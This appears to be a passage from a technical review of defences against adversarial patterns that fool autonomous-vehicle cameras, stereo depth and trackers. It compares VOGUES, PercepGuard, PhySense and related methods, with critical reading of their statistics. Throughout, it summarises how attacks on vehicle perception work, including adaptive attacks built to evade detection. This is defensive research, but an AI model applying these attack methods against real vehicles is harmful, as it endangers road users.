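*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks each object separately. It uses pose estimation to locate the object's parts in the image, such as a pedestrian's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers. A pattern on a tailgate may change the detector's output without hiding the wheels.

1. One network isolates each vehicle or pedestrian in the image, without using the detector's boxes.
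2. A second network finds the object's key points, up to 20 for a vehicle, and the software draws a box around them.
3. For each class, the software tries to pair every box from the detector and tracker with exactly one set of parts. The two boxes in a pair must overlap by at least 50%.
4. If any box or set of parts remains unpaired, the software raises an alarm.
5. If everything pairs up, a further network checks whether the parts move plausibly from frame to frame.

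If a pattern hides a car, the car's parts are still detected, but no box surrounds them. If the pattern drags the track sideways, as in the attack by Jia and colleagues, the box no longer surrounds the parts and is empty. If it turns a car into a "person", the box's class doesn't match the parts. The defence does not cover patterns that create false objects, because a realistic picture of a pedestrian also has a head and limbs.

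Muller and colleagues counted only attacks that had fooled the detector or tracker. In digital tests, the defence detected 99.49% of attacks on pedestrians and all attacks on vehicles. In real driving videos, it detected 30 of 33 attacks that moved a vehicle's track and 33 of 36 that changed a vehicle's label. The label attacks used a 40-inch screen on the back of a moving car, so the pattern could change while its carrier moved. The track attacks used a small projector on the dashboard of the victim's own car, which a real attacker could rarely arrange. The attacks the defence missed were similar cases, such as distant vehicles in the dark.

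On clean driving data, 1.78% of samples caused a false alarm. If each sample is a single frame, that is about one false alarm every 2.4 seconds at the reported 23 frames per second, but false alarms are much rarer if each sample is a whole video. Muller and colleagues also report a rate of 2.98% for surveillance images and an overall rate of 3.29%. The overall rate cannot be an average of the other two because it is higher than both. Combining the two sets of samples gives about 2.3%.

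The check runs on a laptop with a modest graphics processor. Its steps take a total of about 71 milliseconds per frame, so it can reach 23 frames per second only if it starts each frame before finishing the previous one.

The paper compares VOGUES with other checks, using stop signs that an attack had relabelled as pedestrians. VOGUES detected 98.48% of these attacks. KEMLP, which uses logical rules about objects, detected 93.75% with no false alarms. SCEME, which checks whether an object fits in with the others in the scene, detected 81.67% with 8.33% false alarms. It did poorly when few objects were in view, as on a foggy or dark road.

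### When the attacker also moves the parts

An adaptive attacker has to shift or remove the detected parts as well as the box. Muller and colleagues optimised attacks to do both. These attacks needed 21.9% more distortion than ordinary attacks when the defence ran without its final check on movement, and 49.9% more when the check was included. The paper's measurements don't support the claim in its abstract that adaptive attacks need distortion 30 times stronger.

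The average change per pixel was 127 out of 255 brightness levels, which people would easily notice. But conspicuous patterns are common on vehicles and clothing, and nobody in a driverless car has the job of watching for them.

In simulation, when the researchers restricted the changes to surfaces that a projector could reach, 10% of adaptive attacks triggered an alarm, 5% failed for other reasons, and 85% succeeded unnoticed. This simulation assumed a projector of unlimited brightness. In real trials with limited brightness, the defence detected every adaptive attack that fooled the detector or tracker. The researchers estimate that a projector strong enough to work in daylight would cost about $375,000.

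This cost protects against projected patterns but not against a printed texture, which reflects sunlight and needs no projector. An attacker who can cover a whole car may also be able to disguise its wheels and bumpers. The paper does not test a printed texture, so it is unclear how much of the result would apply to one.

Persistence affects only the last step of the defence, where a network checks movement. If the pattern has displaced the object's parts from the start, the network receives no correct sequence for that object. It learned normal movement from videos, so it can still reject an impossible posture, but it may accept a false posture that changes plausibly over time.

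### Overlapping cameras and successive frames

Many vehicles have several cameras with overlapping views. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, train a small network to detect disturbances in three of them. The network takes six images, from the left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments, and reduces each to 64 numbers. One part then compares the cameras, another compares the two moments, and a final layer classifies the current images as clean or as affected by one of three known attacks.

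Two of these attacks interfere with the camera. One uses sound waves to disturb its image stabiliser, which causes blur, and the other uses electromagnetic signals to produce coloured strips in the image. The third adds faint digital noise that makes detectors report objects that aren't there. None of the three uses a pattern on a sign, car or person.

Sahu and colleagues first measured how much damage the attacks do in closed-loop CARLA simulation, on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. They used two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which rely on largely learned systems to turn sensor data into driving decisions. The driving score, which is 100 for a perfect drive, is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation.

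| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every fourth | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every eleventh | 36 | 70 |
| Strong interference | Every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Strong interference | Every fourth | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong interference | Every eleventh | 21.6 | 100 |
| Stronger ghost-object noise | Every frame | 5.4 | 50 |

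Continuous blur severely impaired both agents' driving. The other results are harder to interpret. Interfuser did better under some attacks than with no attack, because it drove so cautiously in the clean run that it ran out of time. Judging by the infraction counts, each setting was probably run only once, and small changes early in a run can alter the traffic that follows.

The detection network classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics processor. CyberDet, an earlier method, was right 98.1% of the time and took 0.26 milliseconds. The test samples came from a different route than the training samples. In some of them, both the current and previous frames were under attack, so the network did not depend on a clean previous frame.

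However, the perfect score applies only to attacks the network saw in training. The network may have learned to recognise blur and coloured strips instead of comparing cameras. A simple measure of sharpness in individual images separated the blurred samples from the others with an AUC of 99.5%. Sahu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the network.

A physical pattern also leaves much less for this method to detect. A patterned car in the overlap between two cameras appears in both images at the position and size that geometry predicts, and it moves correctly between frames. The raw views should therefore be consistent, even if the detector misses the car in both. To expose the attack, the software would have to compare the detections from each view, and the viewing angles would have to differ enough for the pattern to fail in one of them.

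### Lidar and radar as a second source

A printed pattern that misleads a camera does not change the shape of a car, so lidar should still measure a solid object. This makes lidar a good check against some patterns but not others. The table shows the expected effects of flat patterns, based on how the sensors work.

| Effect of the pattern on the camera | What lidar measures | Can comparison expose it? |
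|---|---|---|
| Hides a parked car | A car-sized object | Yes, if lidar alone is enough to confirm an obstacle |
| Turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign | A sign-sized plate | No, because the shape fits both labels |
| Creates a stop sign on a shirt | A person | Only if the software also compares shape and size |
| Projects a pedestrian onto the road | A flat road | Yes |

Chahe and colleagues exploited this weakness when they placed their false stop-sign box over a real sign.

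Sensors also disagree when there is no attack. Sahu and colleagues note that lidar measurements are sparse, that lidar has difficulty detecting dark or shiny surfaces, and that bad weather affects it. Metal reflects radar strongly, but wood is almost transparent to it. A system that brakes whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle will therefore have more false alarms, and one that requires sensors to agree will miss more real objects. An attacker can exploit either rule. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists published attacks on lidar and radar as well as cameras, including one that uses drones at chosen positions to create false lidar points.

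A learned network can merge data from several sensors without checking one against another. Transfuser combines camera images with lidar, but its score fell from 100 to almost zero when all the camera images were blurred, even though the lidar data were correct throughout the experiments in the previous table. The network had no separate rule that let a solid lidar measurement override the camera. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses under attack to its safety controller, which limits the learned system's decisions.

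An object can also deceive both the camera and lidar if the attacker designs its shape and not only its surface. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues optimised the shapes of objects such as traffic cones so that systems combining the two sensors failed to detect them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across object types and fusion methods, and in simulation, an industry-grade driving system hit the object in every run. The deception can persist throughout an approach because the shape stays the same. But placing a specially shaped cone on the road is far easier than reshaping an ordinary car, so lidar is still useful against printed and displayed patterns.

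*PhyScout* checks what is really there by tracking distinctive points across successive images, calculating their positions in space, and testing whether these fit the driving system's output. This takes less than 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A high-contrast pattern may even help, since its corners are easy to track and show that there is a surface at that position.

### Stripes that shift stereo depth

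A stereo camera compares two images taken at the same moment to measure distance. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference, called disparity, is larger for closer objects. If the lenses are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object with a disparity of d pixels is at distance

Z = fB / d

To find the disparity d, the software compares a small area of the left image with areas along the same row of the right image and picks the most similar one. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that if stripes repeat every s pixels, the areas at d + s, d − s and so on match almost as well, so the software can pick the wrong one.

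For example, take a focal length of 1,000 pixels, lenses 12 centimetres apart, and a parked car 10 metres away with stripes that repeat every 4 centimetres. The correct disparity is 12 pixels and the stripes repeat every 4 pixels. A match at 8 pixels puts the car at 15 metres, and one at 16 pixels puts it at 7.5 metres. In general, if the stripes repeat every S metres on the car, a match that is n stripes off gives

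Z′ = Z / (1 + nS/B)

The error is therefore a fixed proportion of the true distance. At 20 metres, the same two mistakes give 30 and 15 metres. If the software keeps making the same mistake, the false distance shrinks smoothly during the approach, so comparing it with earlier frames reveals no sudden jump. However, the parked car would seem to move along the road, which the software could detect by accounting for the vehicle's own speed.

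Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, use this ambiguity to control the measured distance. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated, both of which affect the matching result. Simple repeating patterns are enough, so the texture does not have to be optimised against a neural network. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

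Two standard matching algorithms, three learned models and a second commercial camera, the Intel RealSense D435, had similar weaknesses. In tests of a model that combines stereo images with lidar, adding the second sensor did not by itself solve the problem. In a real driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In CARLA simulations, the attack was feasible at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

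The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, making part of the car seem closer than it was. A small pattern in the right place can be enough to cause this error, and ordinary objects such as fences can cause it without an attacker.

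Repeating a pattern does not always change the measured distance much. In one test in *DepthVanish*, a plain repeated patch changed it only from 7 to 7.1 metres, and the researchers then optimised the spacing within the patch. The small effect of the plain patch may be due to the model, or to how precisely the pattern lines up with the camera's pixels. That alignment changes in every frame as a car approaches, so the largest shifts measured on the ZED2 may not last through a whole approach.

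Other attacks on stereo depth use lights or textures instead of stripes. *DoubleStar* (2021) used strong lights, which the software matched wrongly between the two images, creating a false obstacle nearby. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) covered a whole object with a texture optimised for both cameras' viewpoints. One version blends the object's depth into its surroundings, so the depth map no longer shows a separate obstacle.

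### Checking how ambiguous the match is

A second camera does not protect against this striped-pattern attack, because both cameras record the stripes correctly and the error arises when the software matches parts of one image to parts of the other. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that state-of-the-art defences were ineffective against it. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that models trained on known adversarial patterns resisted those patterns well, but a new search found others that still caused errors.

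Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose using the similarity scores from the matching process to detect and suppress false depths. On an ordinary surface, one position should match clearly better than the rest. On stripes, several positions have nearly the same score, which can reveal the ambiguity before the software selects a distance. For conventional algorithms, the University of Florida describes a software change that detects repeated patterns and stops the system from selecting a wrong distance. For learned models, the researchers changed the models so that they respond differently to such patterns.

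The researchers tested the approach in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors on a controlled test site. The university's account gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or remaining distance error, so it does not show how well the check works.

The check needs no earlier frame, and a persistent pattern produces the same ambiguity each time. The check can show that several distances fit, but not which one is right. If the software discards the depth of a striped tailgate, it must get the distance from another source, such as the unpatterned parts of the car or a separate lidar measurement. Fences and other regular structures would also trigger the check, so a vehicle that brakes at every ambiguous match would often brake unnecessarily.

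## Road tests of whether an object moves as its label says

Suppose a screen on the back of a moving van makes the detector label the van "person". The false label may last for minutes, so a comparison with earlier frames shows no change. But the van still moves like a van. A motion check infers an object's probable type from its track and raises an alarm if that type differs from the detector's label.

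Man and colleagues built PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement matches its label, and tested it with a screen on a moving vehicle. Two later defences add evidence such as the object's size and how other road users react to it, and they also try to correct the label.

### How PercepGuard reads a track

For each frame, PercepGuard takes as input only the object's box, not the image, as four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, its height and its width. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of earlier inputs, processes the boxes in order.

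1. When the tracker supplies a new box bᵢ, the network combines it with the previous summary gᵢ₋₁ to get a new one, gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁). The software doesn't have to store or reprocess the older boxes.
2. A final layer turns the summary into a probability for each class, for example 78% for "car" and 5% for "person".
3. Once the track has a minimum number of frames, the software compares the most probable class with the detector's label. If they differ, it raises an alarm.

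The network learns typical shapes and movements from labelled driving videos. In the BDD100K recordings, cars tended to stay near the centre of the image. Pedestrians on the pavement drifted towards the edge as the camera car approached, and their bounding boxes were taller and narrower than those of cars.

Accuracy levelled off after four or five frames, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But the videos they used had five frames per second, so five frames covered most of a second. At 30 frames per second, an object moves about a sixth as far between frames, and the network might need more frames to recognise the same movement.

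### Why a lasting false label gives more evidence

In this example, a car with a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels is driving at 40 km/h. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall stands 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the car's path. A van 2 metres wide is also 30 metres ahead and drives at the same speed as the car.

| Time | Pedestrian's distance from image centre | Pedestrian's height | Van's distance from image centre | Van's width |
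|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100 pixels | 57 pixels | 0 pixels | 67 pixels |
| 1 second | 159 pixels | 90 pixels | 0 pixels | 67 pixels |
| 2 seconds | 386 pixels | 219 pixels | 0 pixels | 67 pixels |

If a pattern makes the detector label the van "person", little in the first frame besides the shape of the box suggests that the label is wrong. After two seconds, the "person" has stayed in the middle of the road at a constant distance from a car doing 40 km/h. If five independent frames are each twice as likely for a van as for a pedestrian, together they favour the van by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. Real frames are correlated, so the evidence grows more slowly. Unlike ADAV, the check needs no clean frame from before the attack.

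However, motion can only separate classes that move differently. As a camera approaches, a parked car and a pedestrian standing in the same place follow the same path through the image, so only the shape of the bounding box can tell them apart. A sticker that makes a detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign is even harder to catch this way, because both signs are fixed to posts and have similar shapes. PercepGuard is better suited to detecting a false stop sign on a moving carrier, such as the patterned T-shirts in the experiment by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, because real stop signs don't move.

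PercepGuard has no track to check if a hiding attack stops the detector from ever finding the object. Man and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using lidar to look for objects the camera has missed.

An attacker can also falsify an object's movement. Muller and colleagues point out that if a pattern shifts a car's track sideways, the shift can look like an ordinary lane change, which fits the label "car". *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) reports that even a fixed paint scheme can make a vehicle seem to move.

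### Dataset results with and without speed data

Man and colleagues first tested PercepGuard on BDD100K, using five classes: bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. On clean videos, it inferred the wrong class for 5% of objects, which is its false positive rate.

The attacks tried to turn "car" into "person". To design a pattern Δ, the program minimised

‖Δ‖ + 100 · L_label + μ · L_evade

Here ‖Δ‖ measures the strength of the pattern, L_label is large while the detector gives the correct label, and L_evade is large while PercepGuard infers a class other than "person". μ is 0 in an ordinary attack and 100 in an adaptive one. The pattern could change from frame to frame, which is possible on a screen but not with a print.

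The images were 416 × 416 pixels. A patch of 60 × 60 pixels could cover the whole rear of most cars in them. In the table, "detected" is the share of successfully mislabelled objects for which PercepGuard raised an alarm.

| Attack | Data | Cars labelled "person" | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 × 20 pixels | BDD100K | 83.47% | 99.63% |
| Ordinary, 60 × 60 | BDD100K | 92.94% | 100% |
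| Adaptive, 20 × 20 | BDD100K | 73.25% | 98.74% |
| Adaptive, 40 × 40 | BDD100K | 80.49% | 90.33% |
| Adaptive, 60 × 60 | BDD100K | 87.6% | 85.67% |
| Adaptive, 60 × 60 | CARLA, with speed data | 88.76% | 99.35% |
| Adaptive, over half the image | BDD100K | 88.08% | 42.35% |
| Adaptive, over half the image | CARLA, with speed data | 90.67% | 96.91% |

A larger patch gives an adaptive attacker more control over the bounding box. In one BDD100K video of a car ahead, the optimised patch changed the label to "person" and the box from wide to tall and narrow. The box stayed in the middle of the image, but this didn't reveal the attack, because a real pedestrian can also stay there while the camera car waits at a crossing.

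The camera car's own speed resolves this ambiguity. If the car is driving at 40 km/h, an object that stays directly in front of it must be moving at about the same speed. Man and colleagues therefore trained a second version of the network that also receives the car's own velocity and the object's relative velocity. Its detection rate for the largest adaptive patch was 99.35%.

The paper doesn't show how much of the rise from 85.67% to 99.35% came from the speed data. The lower figure is from real videos with five classes, and the higher one is from the CARLA simulator with three (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs). The paper gives no result for the same attack in CARLA without speed data. The two large-area tests differ in the same way, but the gap between their results is so wide that speed data probably explains much of it. On clean CARLA videos, the false positive rate was about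 8% with or without speed data.

Speed data also help only if they are correct. When the researchers let the attacker falsify the car's speed sensor as well as the camera image, detection fell to 85.26%. Falsifying the lidar's relative velocity instead lowered it only to 97.88%, probably because the network can estimate relative velocity from how fast the box grows or shrinks. Falsifying all three inputs lowered it to 72.74%. A known attack on speed sensors works only from a few centimetres away, so falsifying the speed sensor is much harder than mounting a screen on a van.

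In the tests that covered over half the image, the attacker could change everything except the sky, as if with an extremely powerful projector. Such an attack is unlikely on a public road, but the 42.35% result shows that the basic check depends on the attacker having limited control over the boxes. In a separate test, Man and colleagues altered the boxes directly to find out how much control an attacker needs. For 87% of the 181 sequences, the network changed its answer only when the altered boxes overlapped the true ones by 50% or less.

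### A screen on a moving pickup truck

Hoory and colleagues tested their screens on a parked car. Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a second vehicle with a dashcam. In other runs, a small projector on the second vehicle's dashboard cast the image onto the truck. People drove both vehicles, and the researchers analysed the videos afterwards.

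The test drives took place in a campus car park by day and night, and at night on a campus street with a speed limit of at most 25 mph (40 km/h). Some runs displayed ordinary pictures of people or stop signs, and others optimised patches. An attack counted as effective if, in three consecutive frames, the detector gave the truck the intended false label or recognised the displayed object.

| Displayed image | Device | Attacks that took effect | Of these, detected |
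|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a person | Screen | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| Picture of a person | Projector | 58.8% | 100% |
| Picture of a stop sign | Screen | 40.0% | 100% |
| Picture of a stop sign | Projector | 20.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary patch | Screen | 52.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary patch | Projector | 27.3% | 100% |
| Adaptive patch | Screen | 45.5% | 100% |
| Adaptive patch | Projector | 20.0% | 100% |

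The researchers report 45 videos, in which PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks (96%). In both missed attacks, the screen displayed a picture of a person while the vehicles moved at only 2 mph (3 km/h). A pedestrian can walk in front of a car at that speed, so PercepGuard accepted the label. An error at walking pace is less dangerous than one on a fast road, but cars often move this slowly in traffic jams and car parks, and an attacker needs only a photograph to exploit this, not an optimised pattern.

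If the 45 attacks were independent, detecting 43 of them would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 85% to 99%. They were probably not independent, because they involved the same vehicles, devices and locations.

The sample of adaptive attacks is much smaller. The paper gives percentages instead of counts, but the smallest counts that match are 5 effective attacks out of 11 with the screen and 1 out of 5 with the projector. If there were six effective adaptive attacks and PercepGuard detected all of them, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 61% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

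The adaptive patches were also the size that PercepGuard detects most easily. At five metres, the 40-inch screen filled about 20 × 20 pixels of the detector's input, and PercepGuard had detected 98.74% of adaptive patches of that size on BDD100K. Detection fell to 85.67% for larger patches, which would require a screen of about 120 inches. The researchers estimate that such a screen would cost $40,000. A printed sheet of about the same area, for example 2 metres by 2 metres, would cost far less and fit on the back of a large lorry. It could not change from frame to frame, but it would work in sunlight.

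Sunlight overwhelmed both the screen and the projector, so the street tests took place only at night. The road results therefore don't cover a pattern that works outdoors in daylight.

The way the researchers made the patches is another reason for caution. They recorded the truck without the screen, optimised the patches on those recordings, and then drove through the same area again with the patches on display. The second drive never matched the first exactly, and the boxes were less stable than in simulation, even when the patches were supposed to control them. This instability made the attacks easier to detect. A pattern optimised over a wider range of positions might control the boxes better.

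### What a 5% false alarm rate means on the road

A car in town may easily track 20 new objects a minute. If PercepGuard wrongly flags 5% of clean tracks, it raises one false alarm a minute, or 60 an hour. To raise only one in ten hours, or 12,000 tracks, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.008%, 600 times lower.

Attacks are also rare. If one track in 100,000 carries an adversarial pattern, 100,000 tracks produce about 5,000 false alarms and at most one correct one. A vehicle that braked at every alarm would be dangerous. Man and colleagues recommend that the software report an anomaly to the planner instead of making it ignore the object. The planner could then slow the vehicle slightly or rely more on lidar, but it would still have to do so once a minute.

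Two details could change this estimate. Some false alarms may come from confusing cars with trucks or buses, which hardly affects how a vehicle should drive. The rate would be lower if the software raised an alarm only for confusions between broad groups, such as vehicles and pedestrians. However, the 5% seems to be based on one decision per track, while the software compares the labels again in every frame. A track that stays in view for longer therefore gives more chances for a false alarm, as well as more evidence of any attack.

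The paper reports no false positive rate for the road test. The researchers trained the network for that test on CARLA videos so that it could use speed data. A CARLA-trained network wrongly flagged 17% of clean objects in the real BDD100K videos, which would be 3.4 false alarms a minute at 20 tracks a minute.

### Tests of PercepGuard by other teams

Other researchers obtained weaker results in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked BDD100K sequences in which cars appeared as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.781. A 99% detection rate with 5% false positives would give an F1 score of 0.97 if clean and attacked sequences were equally common.

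In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran PercepGuard's official code on their own attacks. It detected 95.9% of them, but the false positive rate was 23.3%. PercepGuard often misclassified pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles. One cause was that the attacks didn't work in every frame, which left gaps in some tracks. Objects then seemed to jump, and PercepGuard mistook a cyclist who seemed to jump for a faster vehicle. A pattern that works only part of the time can therefore disturb the motion check as well as the label. Both teams were presenting competing defences, so they had little reason to tune PercepGuard for their data.

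*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) showed in a test on drones that a single printed pattern can control the box a tracker draws. A person being followed by a drone opens an umbrella printed with the pattern and points it at the drone. The tracker then draws a smaller box, so the person seems to be moving away and the drone flies closer.

The researchers ran PercepGuard's released network on recorded drone videos and counted an alarm whenever it inferred a class other than "pedestrian". It raised an alarm in 0.7% of normal cases and 60.7% of ordinary attacks. They then optimised the umbrella so that the bounding box kept the proportions of a person and shrank gradually, and the alarm rate fell to 2.8%. The change hardly weakened the attack, whose average success rate on one tracker fell from 78.7% to 76.8%.

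This attack changed the apparent distance to the person but not the label, so it falls outside what PercepGuard is designed to detect. An umbrella also covers most of the person behind it, while a patch on a van covers only part of the van. But the result weakens the argument that an attacker cannot make false boxes behave plausibly over time, because the pattern was persistent, moved with its carrier, and was designed to work throughout an approach.

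VOGUES, which checks an object's parts, also did worse in these tests. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% for ordinary attacks to 52.4% for adaptive ones. An umbrella with no adversarial pattern caused an alarm in 66.3% of cases.

### PhySense and the evidence from the rest of the scene

PhySense combines movement with other properties that a pattern on a car's surface is less likely to change. Unlike PercepGuard, it also proposes a corrected label.

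The software first estimates a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera image. From the positions of the box in successive frames, it calculates the object's velocity and acceleration. It then collects four kinds of evidence:

- **Size.** The software compares the length, width and height of the box with the distribution of sizes for each class in a driving dataset.
- **Texture.** It samples eight small areas of the object at random and estimates whether their surface looks more like, for example, metal or cloth.
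- **Behaviour.** A recurrent network identifies actions such as turning or changing lanes from the object's movement, and fixed rules remove physically impossible answers.
- **Interactions.** Rules identify pairs of objects that seem to react to each other. If a pattern makes a van look like a person to the detector, the driver behind the van still keeps a distance from it and matches its speed.

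A conditional random field, a statistical model that chooses the labels for a group of related objects together, combines this evidence. Each object is a node in a graph, and a line connects any two objects that interact. The software looks for the set of labels y with the highest total score:

S(y) = Σₖ [ Σ_f p(yₖ | f) + Σ_b p_b(k) · w₁(yₖ) ] + Σ_(k,j) w₂(yₖ, yⱼ)

For object k, p(yₖ | f) is the probability of label yₖ given the object's size or texture f. The term p_b(k) is the probability that the object is showing behaviour b, counted only for behaviours that belong to label yₖ. The last sum covers all pairs of interacting objects. The weights w₁ and w₂ are learned in training and reflect how informative behaviour and interactions are for each label.

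In a simplified example with invented numbers, a pattern on a van resembles cloth. For the label "person", the van scores 0.6 for texture, 0.02 for size, 0.1 for behaviour and 0.1 for its interaction with the car behind, a total of 0.82. For "vehicle", it scores 0.3 for texture, 0.95 for size, 0.8 for behaviour and 0.5 for the interaction, a total of 2.55. PhySense therefore selects "vehicle". Because this differs from the detector's label, it raises an alarm and proposes the correction.

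PhySense also uses earlier frames to save time. If its own label for an object matched the detector's in earlier frames and the detector's label hasn't changed, PhySense keeps that label and skips the full calculation. If a persistent pattern causes the detector to mislabel an object but PhySense detects the error, the two labels don't match, so PhySense keeps checking the object. But if the pattern causes both systems to give the same false label at the start, PhySense could keep that label without checking it again.

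### PhySense on datasets and on the road

Yu and colleagues digitally added patches to objects in videos from nuScenes, KITTI and CARLA, adjusting each patch in every frame to fit the object's angle and position. They counted only objects that the detector had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly during it. The table shows results for large patches. Results for small patches were similar.

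| Dataset | Objects mislabelled | Detected | Label corrected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 15,810 | 99.65% | 98.34% | 5.14% |
| KITTI | 3,737 | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| CARLA | 13,089 | 99.88% | 98.86% | 5.05% |

Most of the remaining errors were confusions between cars and trucks. The false positive rate on nuScenes and CARLA is about the same as PercepGuard's in its own evaluation, so the estimate of one false alarm a minute applies here too. The paper gives a false negative rate of 5.43% on nuScenes, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 99.65%.

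The researchers retrained the system without each kind of evidence in turn to measure how much each contributed. The share of corrected labels fell from 98.3% to 70.2% without size, 83.3% without behaviour, 87.0% without texture and 88.6% without interactions. Size mattered more than movement, which is useful against patterns on stationary objects because a parked car is still much longer than a standing pedestrian.

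PhySense took an average of 37 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, which is fast enough for a camera running at 20 frames per second. In simulation, the delay shifted the car's path by less than three centimetres on average.

The researchers drove a Tesla Model 3 for a total of 8.6 hours in car parks, in residential areas and on larger roads. They displayed the patterns on a small two-door car and an SUV, using paper prints attached to the bodywork, screens mounted at the back, and a 4,000-lumen projector placed at a distance. They copied the Tesla's camera recordings from a USB drive and analysed them with their own detector and PhySense, so the tests did not evaluate Tesla's perception software.

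In the road tests, PhySense corrected slightly fewer labels than it did on the datasets, mainly because passing vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians sometimes blocked the view. It could use earlier frames when the view was blocked briefly, but longer blockages remained a problem. It performed similarly against printed, displayed and projected patterns.

These tests go further than PercepGuard's because they include paper patterns, which don't need darkness to work. The screen and projector attacks often failed in daylight, so the researchers tested them mainly on roads in the evening and in garages. The 8.6 hours are driving time, not a count of separate attacks. At 20 tracks a minute, they would produce about 10,300 tracks, and a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 500 false alarms.

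### Adaptive attacks on PhySense

Adaptive patterns rarely succeeded on the road. Yu and colleagues tried three adaptive strategies. The first disrupted the texture and behaviour analysis, and 12.0% of its patterns got past PhySense at least once. The second improved the pattern using only the final outputs of PhySense and the detector, and 7.0% of its patterns succeeded at least once. The third tried to deceive PhySense several times in a row to exploit the labels carried forward from earlier frames, but none of its patterns worked.

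Most patterns failed because the detector and PhySense did not give the same false label consistently over time. A long encounter helps this defence, because the attacker has to keep the two labels matching from frame to frame.

These figures may partly reflect how hard the attacks were to optimise. Because of how parts of PhySense work, an attacker can't calculate how a small change in the pattern affects the result, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which tries many patterns and combines the best ones. In the third strategy, the search often got stuck. Yu and colleagues expect that the second strategy could do better with more time and queries. The same doubt applied to PAD's results in the benchmark of patch defences.

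The first strategy also left out size, even though removing size had done the most damage in the researchers' other experiment. They chose texture and behaviour because the trained model weighted both heavily. PhySense estimates size with a neural network from the same camera image. A pattern that changed a van's apparent dimensions as well as its label would be a more demanding test.

### An energy score for conflicts between appearance and movement

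*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, January 2026) presents a faster method that compares appearance and movement inside one network. The network receives the detector's internal image features for an object and the object's position, size, velocity and acceleration.

The network splits the object's movement into a slow part, which is its general course, such as a car braking steadily, and a fast part, which is jitter, the small jumps of the box from frame to frame. Trackers usually treat jitter as noise, but adversarial patterns often cause it because their effect varies slightly with every change in distance and angle. The network uses each part to search for matching features in the object's appearance. If the two searches find conflicting features, that is a further sign of an attack.

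At the end, the network produces two sets of class probabilities, P from appearance and Q from movement. The energy score measures how far they disagree:

E = Σ_y P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)] + Σ_y Q(y) ln[Q(y)/P(y)]

The score is zero if the two sets are identical. With only two classes, the score is about 0.08 if appearance gives "person" 90% and movement gives it 80%, and about 0.68 if appearance gives it 70% and movement gives it 30%. The software keeps the label based on appearance if the score is below 0.2, and switches to the label based on movement if the score is above 0.2.

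In example sequences from nuScenes, the score stayed around 0.05 for clean objects. The score rose to between 0.6 and 0.9 once a patch took effect, and it stayed high. It also reached or slightly exceeded the threshold when a clean vehicle braked sharply, but only briefly. Software that waited for several high scores in a row could therefore avoid some false alarms and still detect a persistent pattern. Buses and trucks were the easiest to distinguish from attacks, while pedestrians and bicycles were harder because their normal movement is less regular.

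The table compares the method with PhySense on nuScenes, using large patches of one published design.

| Method | Detected | Label corrected | False positives | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhySense | 91.5% | 86.5% | 8.8% | 42 ms |
| Energy score | 93.5% | 92.1% | 4.1% | 19 ms |

The method saves time by reusing features that the detector has already computed. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain. Yu and colleagues reported that PhySense corrected about 98% of labels on nuScenes, while Liu and colleagues measured 86.5%. The two studies used different detectors and patch sizes, so both figures could be right. But the gap between them is about twice as large as the improvement over PhySense that Liu and colleagues report for their own method. Liu and colleagues also tested PercepGuard and found a false positive rate of 23.6%, almost the same as in the PhySense study.

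Liu and colleagues also tested their trained network with detectors it had not been trained with. For medium-sized patches on nuScenes, the share of corrected labels fell from 90.6% with the original detector, YOLOv8, to 77.0% with Faster R-CNN and 75.8% with CenterNet. False positives roughly doubled, to about 10%. The network still works with other detectors, but a manufacturer that updated its detector would probably have to retrain it.

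For the adaptive tests, the attacker knew the detector and the defence completely but could not interfere with the tracker.

| Attack on nuScenes | Detected | Label corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Not adaptive | 93.5% | 92.1% |
| Makes the boxes move smoothly | 80.5% | 78.6% |
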